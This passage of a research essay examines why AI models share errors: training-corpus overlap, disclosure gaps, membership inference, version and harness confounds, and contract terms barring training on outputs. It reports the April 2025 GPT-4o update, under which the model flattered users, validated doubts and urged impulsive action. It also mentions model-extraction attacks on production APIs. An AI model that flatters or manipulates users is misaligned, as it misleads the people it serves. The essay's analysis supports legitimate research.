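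The gap between Alder and Birch is realistic. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an open corpus, compares two widely used quality filters on one snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one filter rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. One filter, from the FineWeb-Edu corpus, selects for educational value. The other, from the DCLM corpus, was trained on examples of instruction-following and popular explanations from Reddit. The choice affects what models get wrong. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and academic knowledge, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense.

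Even two developers with the same crawl and filter can end up with different pages. Before filtering, software extracts the text from each web page and discards the menus and advertisements. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extraction programs on the same pages and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one program. The filter's threshold also affects how much text remains. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering the required FineWeb-Edu score from 3 to 2 enlarges the corpus from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens.

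Open corpora also provide examples like Alder and Cedar. In *Zyda*, Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) merged seven of them, including the Pile, and removed duplicates. SlimPajama shrank by 60%, but most of what it lost probably survived under another corpus's name, because the researchers had given it the lowest priority when choosing which copy of a document to keep. They were not surprised to find so many duplicates, since almost all open corpora come from Common Crawl.

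Measured overlap also depends on what counts as the same text. Tokpanov and colleagues started with 1.96 trillion tokens. Filtering and removing documents that were at least 80% similar left 1.53 trillion, and lowering the threshold to 40% left 1.30 trillion. At the lower threshold, they began to catch the same scientific paper in two formats, which is presumably one text as far as errors are concerned. A published overlap figure would therefore need to state its threshold.

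### What developers publish

The main survey of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on.

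The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced many of the criteria and made others stricter, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, that scored between 14 and 32. The other nine averaged about 49. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

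A developer could score well on most of the index's data criteria without revealing how much its corpus overlaps with another developer's. The criteria cover a company's five largest public datasets and its mix of languages and subjects. Alder and Birch could both truthfully name Common Crawl as one of those datasets. The two criteria that come closer to revealing overlap are whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether an outsider could replicate it from the description.

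In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 index's criteria to individual models in an October 2026 audit. Their sample has 41 entries from 17 model families, and each entry is a release or a group of variants documented together. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Of the 24 releases compared with a predecessor in the same family, 11 scored lower, six scored higher and seven were unchanged. Only two entries met the criterion for language mix, and only three met the criterion for subject mix.

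The audit covers only open models, so it includes Google's Gemma but not Gemini. Even so, the 27 open-weight entries, whose developers release the parameters but say little about how they made them, averaged only 5.2. The 14 fully open entries averaged 16.1, partly because releasing data and code earns points. None of those 14 met the language criterion, but a researcher who has the corpus can count the languages. A poorly described fully open model is much more useful for measuring overlap than a well-described open-weight model.

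Meta's Llama models show how a total score can mislead. Llama 1 scored 10, Llama 2 scored 6 and Llama 3.1 scored 8, but the points that Llama 3.1 regained were mostly for explaining how Meta cleaned and filtered the data. The scores for disclosing where the data came from fell from 2 to 1 to 0. Only the Llama 1 report names the sources and gives the proportion of training drawn from each. These proportions are the closest thing in the series to the weights in the overlap formula.

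Meta's score could fall without Meta withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation to a later model only if the developer explicitly said it still applied. Some of the lost points may therefore concern practices that never changed. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring and then checked every entry themselves, with the second checker working from existing scores. Individual scores could be wrong, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between the open-weight and fully open groups.

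### Reasons for secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose in its technical report how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Competition is a plausible reason because architectures are broadly similar across companies, and a good data mix is expensive to discover but easy to copy from a description.

Copyright is another reason not to disclose training data. Rights holders could learn from a list of training documents whom to sue and for what. Wan and colleagues mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one such case. Developers also license text from publishers and online platforms, and little is publicly known about those contracts. Developers can also argue that attackers could use a list of the sites they rely on to decide where to plant misleading text, and that corpora contain personal information.

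These pressures don't affect every company equally. IBM scored 95 on the 2025 index, and companies that mainly sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as other companies for disclosing how they build their models. Corporate customers may insist on knowing where the data came from. But IBM isn't competing with OpenAI or Google to build the strongest model, so its openness doesn't show that disclosure would do those companies little harm. Some laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary can omit everything needed to calculate overlap.

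### An explanation nobody could test

When developers do not disclose their training data, researchers may be unable to test whether it explains a difference between models. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write in two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. GPT-4o Mini produced an average of 155 usable words per request in Hausa, and Gemini produced 25. In Fongbe, the averages were 57 and 1.4. The researchers thought differences in training data were the most likely explanation, but they called this hypothesis "untestable with current information" because neither company discloses the languages in its corpus.

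Other explanations fit their results. Gemini's replies were short even before the researchers discarded unusable text, averaging 32 words in Hausa and 18 in Fongbe, against 155 and 119 for GPT-4o Mini. Google's post-training may have favoured brevity. The study also capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and if hidden reasoning counted toward that limit, some replies would have been cut off. The researchers wrote all their requests in English but asked only for replies in Hausa or Fongbe. If they had also asked for English replies and Gemini had again written only 30 words, a shortage of Hausa text would be an unlikely explanation.

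Knowing the two companies' language mixes would show whether the supposed difference in data exists, though not whether it caused the gap.

### What outsiders can find out

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. The simplest tests measure the probability the model assigns to the text, since models usually predict text better after training on it. But predictable text gets a high probability even if the model never trained on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the document.

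Early tests for whether a document was in a model's training data seemed to work well. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. Another team found that a classifier that counted words, with no access to the model, could identify 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, because it was detecting the age of the articles. Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from the Pythia models by comparing text from before and after one point in the same shuffled training stream. None of the six methods they tried on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters was significantly better than chance.

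Much stronger attacks exist, but they involve training many reference models. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how much a good reference helps. AUC in the table is the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection.

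| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.566 | not reported |
| Checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data and recipe, different seed | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 13 |

Individual training documents are hard to identify even with the exact counterfactual. When Banaei and colleagues set the test to flag 1% of unseen documents by mistake, it caught only 3.8% of the training documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Short forum posts were much easier to identify, and the unadjusted test caught 52% of them with a threshold set just for them.

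The main obstacle to running this test on a commercial model is getting a good reference model. An outsider would need to train one on nearly the same corpus, which is what the outsider is trying to discover. The test also needs the probability of each token, which a commercial interface may not provide. Post-training is a smaller obstacle. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

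A test that is unreliable for individual documents might still help estimate what share of them a developer trained on, much as an unreliable medical test can help estimate how common a disease is. Suppose an outsider tests 10,000 web pages with the method that catches 3.8% of training documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test should flag 2.4% of the pages if the developer trained on half of them, and 1% if it trained on none, so the outsider could estimate the share used from the share flagged. But if the false alarm rate on this model is 1.5%, a developer that used none of the pages will appear to have used 18% of them.

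In practice, an outsider is likely to mistake training on similar pages for training on the pages being tested. In the OLMo experiment, training on some arXiv papers also raised the probability the model assigned to arXiv papers it had not seen. That increase was almost twice the additional increase for the papers it had trained on. To estimate how much two developers' training data overlap, the outsider would have to avoid this error for both, and would still not know how often or at what stage of training each model saw a page.

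Testing a collection is more promising. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its archive could combine the evidence from many articles. It would need comparable articles that the developer definitely didn't use, such as unpublished ones, and a good reference model. If it ran the test on two developers' models, it could learn that both had used the archive, but not how much of their training text the two developers share.

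Memorised text gives stronger evidence about individual documents. If a model can recite a long, distinctive passage word for word, it very probably trained on a copy, or on another model's output that contained the passage. But models mostly memorise text that they have seen many times. Almost every model can recite a famous speech, so two models' shared ability to do so is little evidence that their training data is otherwise similar. Failure to recite a passage is also weak evidence that a model did not train on it, because models cannot recite most of their training text.

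Contamination tests check only whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data. With an open corpus, researchers can mostly do this by searching for matching text. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the builders of one open mathematics corpus removed every document that shared a run of 13 tokens or words with any of four standard tests. This method would miss a paraphrased question. For a closed model, outsiders have to rely on membership inference or memorisation, which have the problems described earlier.

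Contamination is still worth checking in studies of shared errors, since two models that trained on the same faulty answer key may both repeat its mistakes. But a benchmark is a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, so finding that two models both trained on it doesn't show whether they share the rest of their training data.

### Common sources that leave no common documents

Even a full comparison of two corpora could miss important connections between them, such as two pages that make the same false claim in different words. Synthetic data, which is training text written by a language model, makes this more likely. Nemotron-CC describes using models to rephrase web pages to get more training text, and acknowledges that the new versions were not checked for accuracy. If two developers use the same model to rewrite different pages, and it tends to get dates wrong in the same way,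 their corpora may contain many of the same errors even if they have no documents in common.

A model can also influence a corpus without writing any of it. FineWeb-Edu's filter was trained on 450,000 ratings of educational value by Meta's Llama 3, and it removed about 92% of the original dataset. Every developer that uses FineWeb-Edu therefore trains on pages selected according to Llama 3's ratings, even if it has never used Llama itself. The Nemotron-CC team left out this filter because of the licence on Llama's output, and instead used the DCLM filter and ratings from two other models.

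Data vendors are another possible link between developers. Companies such as Turing, Mercor and Scale AI supply training data written or rated by people, much of it for post-training. If two developers hire the same vendor, the same workers may write examples for both, following similar instructions. Under the 2025 index, companies are asked to name their five largest sources of such data and to publish the instructions.

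All these links, like unacknowledged distillation, raise agreement between models whose measured corpus overlap is low. An analyst running a regression will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of training data and may credit the agreement to architecture or to the difficulty of the questions. For example, if a vendor's briefing document contains the wrong date for a treaty, Alder's and Birch's models could both learn the error, even if the two developers had published their entire pretraining corpora and shown that they did not overlap.

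## Many changes at once between model versions

A researcher who can't find out what two companies trained on could compare two versions of one company's model instead. Alder's old and new models probably share most of their training text, much of their code, and the same data vendors, even if Alder publishes nothing about this. Whatever stayed the same can't explain a difference between the versions. If the new one makes fewer of the mistakes that Birch's model makes, the reason must be something Alder changed.

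Between major versions, an AI company often trains a new base model on newer data, revises its post-training, rewrites the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) and adds tools such as web search. Users usually get all of these changes on the same day.

### Two models out of sixteen

These are four changes, counting the new data as part of the new base model. Alder could make or leave out each one, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible models. It released two of them, one with none of the changes and one with all four.

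Describing all 16 models takes 16 numbers:

$$1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16$$

If a new model differs from the old one by four changes, its score is the sum of 16 numbers: the old model's score, the effect of each change alone, six interactions between pairs of changes, four among sets of three, and one among all four. Subtracting the old model's score from the new model's gives the sum of the other 15 numbers, but no further testing of these two models can determine how much each one contributes.

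An improvement could come entirely from an interaction between changes that would have had no effect alone. For example, the new model might make fewer mistakes only because it has both a search tool and instructions in its system prompt for when to search.

Even if the changes do not interact, there are five unknowns and only two models to measure. Waiting for more releases makes this worse, because a release with four new changes adds four unknowns and only one measurement.

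Alder can make some of the missing models without any training, by swapping the system prompt and tools. Testing both of its trained models with all four combinations of prompt and tools covers eight of the 16. The other eight need two more rounds of post-training, one applying the new recipe to the old base model and one applying the old recipe to the new base.

Outsiders can do part of this through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model. If they supply the same prompt and tools to both versions, only the base model and the post-training still differ. They then have two of four models, the same problem as in the original comparison of Alder and Birch.

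### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes in the update in unusual detail.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training. Its staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

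Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the model. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

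OpenAI changed its explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may each have contributed when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

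The obvious experiment is to repeat the post-training without the thumbs-up reward and measure sycophancy again. OpenAI reported no such result, though it had only a week and may have run the experiment later. Even with access to the data and code, it could offer only a plausible explanation. The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible.

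Between Sunday night and the rollback, ChatGPT ran the updated model with a revised system prompt. Outsiders could have estimated the effect of the prompt alone by asking ChatGPT the same questions on Sunday afternoon and early on Monday. But OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it proactively, so few people would have been running such a test.

### Changes that arrive on different days

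Timing made it easier to separate the causes of a similar problem in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the trained models.

| Change | In force |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April |
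| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's idle time | 26 March to 10 April |
| System prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April |

Together, the three changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. But each change was active on its own for at least three days, and none was active from 10 to 16 April. A user who had run the same programming tasks on Opus 4.6 every day could have estimated the three effects afterward. The estimates would have been rough, since the instruction about short replies arrived with other prompt changes, and the tasks would have needed hour-long breaks to trigger the bug.

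Anthropic tested the system prompt more directly by removing lines to see what each one did and rerunning a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is a controlled comparison, and it took little compute because it didn't require training a model.

The API was unaffected throughout, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 there would have found nothing wrong, even though users' complaints about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code were right.

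### The trained model and the served system

Those two groups were using the same trained model in different served systems. A served system is everything behind a model's public name, including the system prompt, filters and any routing to other models. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a name stable if it always leads to the same configuration:

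$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $i$ is the name, $c$ is the circumstances of a request, such as its date, region and user, and $s$ is the configuration that answers it. A finding about "GPT-4o" applies to other requests only if the name is stable across the range of circumstances $C$ that includes theirs.

Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis made 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind a response. None of the six model names they followed, including those with a date, was stable enough to show that the system behind it was unchanged. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, though, since it could reflect different hardware.

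In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in model output. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a minimal request to 189 endpoints, each of which serves one model from one provider. They recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the provider has changed nothing, so they compared averages over several requests. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints.

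In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish fine-tuning from a change of hardware. It is still useful for a long study, because a researcher can discard any comparison that spans a change. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large gateway return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test for the others. The test tracks inputs where a tiny change to the model can greatly alter its replies.

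Google Cloud offers names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so a script that uses one will eventually test a different model without anyone editing it. Researchers may also be unable to keep their own settings between versions. Many fix the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. But according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature except the default, so a study that ran Opus 4.6 at temperature zero can't repeat its procedure on Opus 4.7.

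### Questions that an older model answers

A different model answers some of the questions sent to Claude Fable 5. Automatic classifiers check every request, and Anthropic's apps pass any flagged request to a less capable model, a process called fallback. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic used fallback to Opus 4.8 for all topics related to biology and cybersecurity.

In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to another model by about 85% in testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A few kinds of request about building frontier language models can also trigger a fallback.

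A test in these subjects therefore partly measures the older model:

$$\text{measured score} = (1-f)\,F + f\,O$$

Here $f$ is the share of questions that fall back to the older model, $F$ is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answers, and $O$ is the older model's accuracy on the rest. If 60% of the questions on a biology test fall back, with $F$ at 90% and $O$ at 75%, the measured score is 81%. Cutting the fallbacks by 85% leaves the older model answering 9% of the questions. If the two accuracies stay the same, the score rises to about 89% without any retraining of Fable 5.

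The distortion can be larger when measuring agreement between models. Suppose a researcher compares the mistakes of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity questions, and 60% of the questions both got wrong had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote both answers to those questions, so the answers will usually match. If the two models give the same wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, the measured agreement is about 80%.

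Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also fall back to Opus 4.8 on such questions. A comparison of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could therefore partly compare Opus 4.8 with itself. In a regression like Kim and colleagues', this would raise the company coefficient for a reason unrelated to shared training.

Anthropic's apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, so a researcher can exclude answers from a fallback model. On the API, a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. Either way, the researcher never learns how Fable 5 would have answered, and the missing questions aren't a random sample. Approved partners can get closer to knowing, because Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. They could compare the two to measure what the safeguards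 do.

### What the test harness changes

The people who run a test also add a harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which is known as compaction. But the two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. ARC Prize published the full set of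 combinations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching the harness changes the score by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one with the Provider Adapter. The two factors interact, which the pair of headline scores couldn't have shown. With the Standard harness, Astra did much better with no reasoning than with low effort. That is odd, and repeated runs would help show whether the effect is real.

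OpenAI had reported a similar result two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an interest in promoting a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

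Using one harness for every model doesn't make the comparison controlled. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than other models. A shared harness can also cause different models to make the same errors. If it makes two models lose track of their earlier moves, both may repeat the same failed move, whatever they trained on.

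Comparing scores from different harnesses is even worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that much of the coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. This makes the gap between the two models look like 92 points, when it is 55 points with the Standard harness for both.

### Retired snapshots

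Comparing versions also requires that the old one still runs. Developers offer fixed, dated versions called snapshots, but retire them to free up computing capacity. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A two-year study would outlast the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its date. It would also outlast Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic set to retire on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name.

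Researchers can keep a retired model's answers, rescore them if the answer key turns out to be wrong, and compare them with a newer model's answers to the same questions. But they can't run the old model in a new harness, measure how much its answers vary from run to run, or ask it a control question that nobody thought of at the time.

The sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o is already unavailable. OpenAI's shutdown list includes GPT-4o snapshots from August and November 2024, but not that version. OpenAI plans to shut those snapshots down on 14 January 2027.

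Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away researchers' access to them for comparative studies. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number of models served. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which people can still request on the API. It has also committed to preserving the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, so it could bring others back for a study. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it.

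### Releases that share a base model

Comparing versions works much better when a developer keeps the same base model and changes only the post-training. Apart from chance, any difference between the two versions is then the effect of the new post-training on that base. DeepSeek has come close to this several times with open-weight models.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and an updated version, V3-0324, the following March. DeepSeek describes their structure as "exactly the same," but this doesn't establish that they share a base model, because one trained from scratch on different data could also have the same structure. DeepSeek (2025) announced better reasoning, front-end development and tool use, but did not explain how it achieved them. *Model Overview*, an unofficial page about the update, credits improved post-training.

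A common base is therefore likely but not certain. Outsiders can check further because DeepSeek published the parameters of V3's base model. Post-training usually changes parameters only slightly, while pretraining again from a different seed would produce completely different ones. It would be harder to rule out that DeepSeek had trained the old base a little longer on new text.

R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model from January 2025, has better documentation. According to its technical report, R1 and R1-Zero both started from V3's base model. R1-Zero was an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good answers. Including V3's own, that makes at least three kinds of post-training on one base.

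A researcher could compare V3 and R1 with the same model from another company. Suppose V3 gives the same wrong answer as that model on 50% of the questions both get wrong, and R1 does so on 60%. DeepSeek's pretraining corpus and architecture can't explain the increase, because V3 and R1 share them. Part of the increase might come through R1's higher accuracy, but that part would also be an effect of post-training.

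The errors that V3 and R1 share may not all come from their base model. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to generate some of V3's post-training data, so both could have picked up the same mistake after pretraining. Testing the base model on the same question is more informative than comparing V3 and R1 alone. If the base model already tends to give the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from pretraining.

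The researcher should run all these models from downloaded copies with identical settings. DeepSeek sets the temperature to 0.3 in its own apps and converts the temperature API users request, so the versions it serves could differ for reasons unrelated to training.

Even then, the comparison treats post-training as a single factor, so it can't separate the effects of the examples, the rewards and the teacher unless a developer releases a model after each stage, as the Allen Institute did with Tülu 3. Each DeepSeek model also comes from a single run. The same post-training might affect Alibaba's or Google's base model differently.

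OpenAI has said that every update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, but in its account of the April 2025 episode it didn't say whether the base model stayed the same. If it did, successive versions of GPT-4o could have supported the same kind of comparison while they were still available.

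## Contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs

Outsiders can compare V3 and R1 only because DeepSeek happened to release both. To find out how much distillation contributes to shared errors, a researcher could train student models that differ only in their teacher.

The researcher would take an open-weight base model and 100,000 prompts. Two teachers, developer A's model and developer B's model, would each answer all the prompts, and people would write a third set of answers. The researcher would train one copy of the base model on each set, using the same number of tokens and steps, and repeat each run with several seeds. The researcher would then test all the copies and both teachers on questions that were not among the prompts. The table shows invented results, counting only questions that both the copy and the teacher got wrong.

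| Copy trained on | Same wrong answer as A | Same wrong answer as B |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers ($S_A$) | 58% | 47% |
| B's answers ($S_B$) | 50% | 55% |
| Human answers ($S_H$) | 45% | 44% |

If $g(S,T)$ is the agreement between copy $S$ and teacher $T$, the pull toward a copy's own teacher is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(S_A,A) - g(S_B,A)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(S_B,B) - g(S_A,B)\big)$$

which is 8 points here. If one set of answers simply made a copy agree more with both teachers by the same amount, that would cancel out. Each copy also agrees with the other copy's teacher more than the human-text copy does, by 5 and 3 points. Perhaps A and B already share errors, or perhaps training on any assistant's answers has this effect.

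This experiment would show how strongly distillation can make models' errors more alike. To estimate how much distillation contributes to the agreement between A's and B's commercial models, the researcher would also need to know how much of A's output B trained on. If B used none, distillation from A contributes nothing to that agreement, even if the experiment found a large effect.

The effect might also be small. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. Specific errors might transfer just as poorly, or a model might learn the particular false claims in the answers it is trained on.

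For researchers who want to use current commercial models as teachers, the terms of service are a bigger obstacle than cost. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca project paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 training examples.

### What customers may not do

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models mainly intended to classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. They may also use it to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service.

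The fine-tuning exception would permit the part of the experiment in which an OpenAI model is both student and teacher. It would not permit the researcher to train another copy on a competitor's answers. A researcher could argue that a copy trained only to choose between options A, B, C and D is a classifier, but that is a bit of a stretch, and the researcher still couldn't give the copy to anyone who wanted to check the results.

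Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude to train competing models unless Anthropic expressly approves, and from helping anyone else do so. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same restriction for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's European consumer terms also forbid using output to develop competing models, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

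Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to develop competing models, with no exception for classifiers. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the company behind Grok, goes further. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid business customers from training any AI system on Grok's output unless their order form allows it.

Meta is the exception among these companies, at least for its open-weight Llama models. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

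| Provider | Training on outputs | Stated exceptions or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No competing models | Undistributed classifiers; fine-tuning on OpenAI's service |
| Anthropic | No competing models | Anthropic's approval |
| Google (Gemini API) | No competing models | None |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | No AI systems of any kind | Permission in the order form |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | Allowed | "Llama" in the name of distributed models |

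### Clauses against reverse engineering

A researcher who can't train a student model might try to find out more about the existing models instead, but the contracts restrict this too. OpenAI prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks" and other attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. Google forbids attempts to reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of its service, including the underlying data and models.

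These clauses cover some of the best methods for learning about a closed model's architecture. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API requests to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This revealed the width of each network, which OpenAI hadn't published. They got OpenAI's permission, and without it the same requests would probably count as a breach.

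It is less clear whether the clauses cover membership inference. A test of whether Gemini trained on a particular newspaper doesn't copy the newspaper out of the model, so one could argue that it extracts nothing. But the test is meant to reveal something about the underlying data, and Google might see that as reverse engineering.

Some restrictions affect even ordinary measurement. When Gemini answers using Google Search, customers may not "analyze" or "otherwise learn from" the results, with limited exceptions such as evaluating how an application displays them. On a plain reading, this would forbid a study of whether search reduces the errors that Gemini shares with other models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally don't allow scripts to use the Claude app, so a researcher automating thousands of questions has to use the API, which may behave differently. SpaceXSI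 (2026) prohibits "adversarial prompting."

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering doesn't apply where it would conflict with the law, and Anthropic's consumer terms and SpaceXSI's usage policy have similar exceptions. EU law, for example, gives lawful users of a computer program some rights to observe and test how it works, whatever their contract says. It is uncertain whether those rights extend to a model that runs on someone else's servers.

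### Does a research model compete?

A university that trains a small model, publishes a paper about it and never offers the model to the public isn't competing with OpenAI in the ordinary sense, because it isn't taking OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers may train models that don't compete with Anthropic's. The Alpaca team seems to have read OpenAI's terms similarly, since it released its model for academic research only and gave those terms as one reason for ruling out commercial use.

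It is risky to assume that the contracts allow researchers to train a language model on outputs as long as they never distribute it. OpenAI lets customers train classifiers on the condition that they keep them to themselves. That exception would be largely unnecessary if the ban already excluded every undistributed model, which suggests that a language model could "compete" without being distributed.

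Anthropic's guidance defines prohibited models mostly by type. It allows tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarisation, and prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. The copies in the distillation experiment would be general text generators. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models," which, read literally, would rule out a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels. It also says that customers need written permission to train any AI model, but then lists kinds they may train. A cautious university lawyer would probably tell the researcher to ask Anthropic for permission.

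An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* prohibited using Grok to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it. The current version prohibits using Grok's outputs to train any AI system, so it covers a research model whether or not that model competes with Grok.

None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google terms discussed here contains a general exemption for research, so a researcher would need permission from both teachers' developers to run this experiment. Either could refuse. Developers might also favor the studies that seem least likely to embarrass them, which would bias the published results on distillation. A safe-access scheme for auditors could avoid some of these problems.

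### Would a court enforce the ban?

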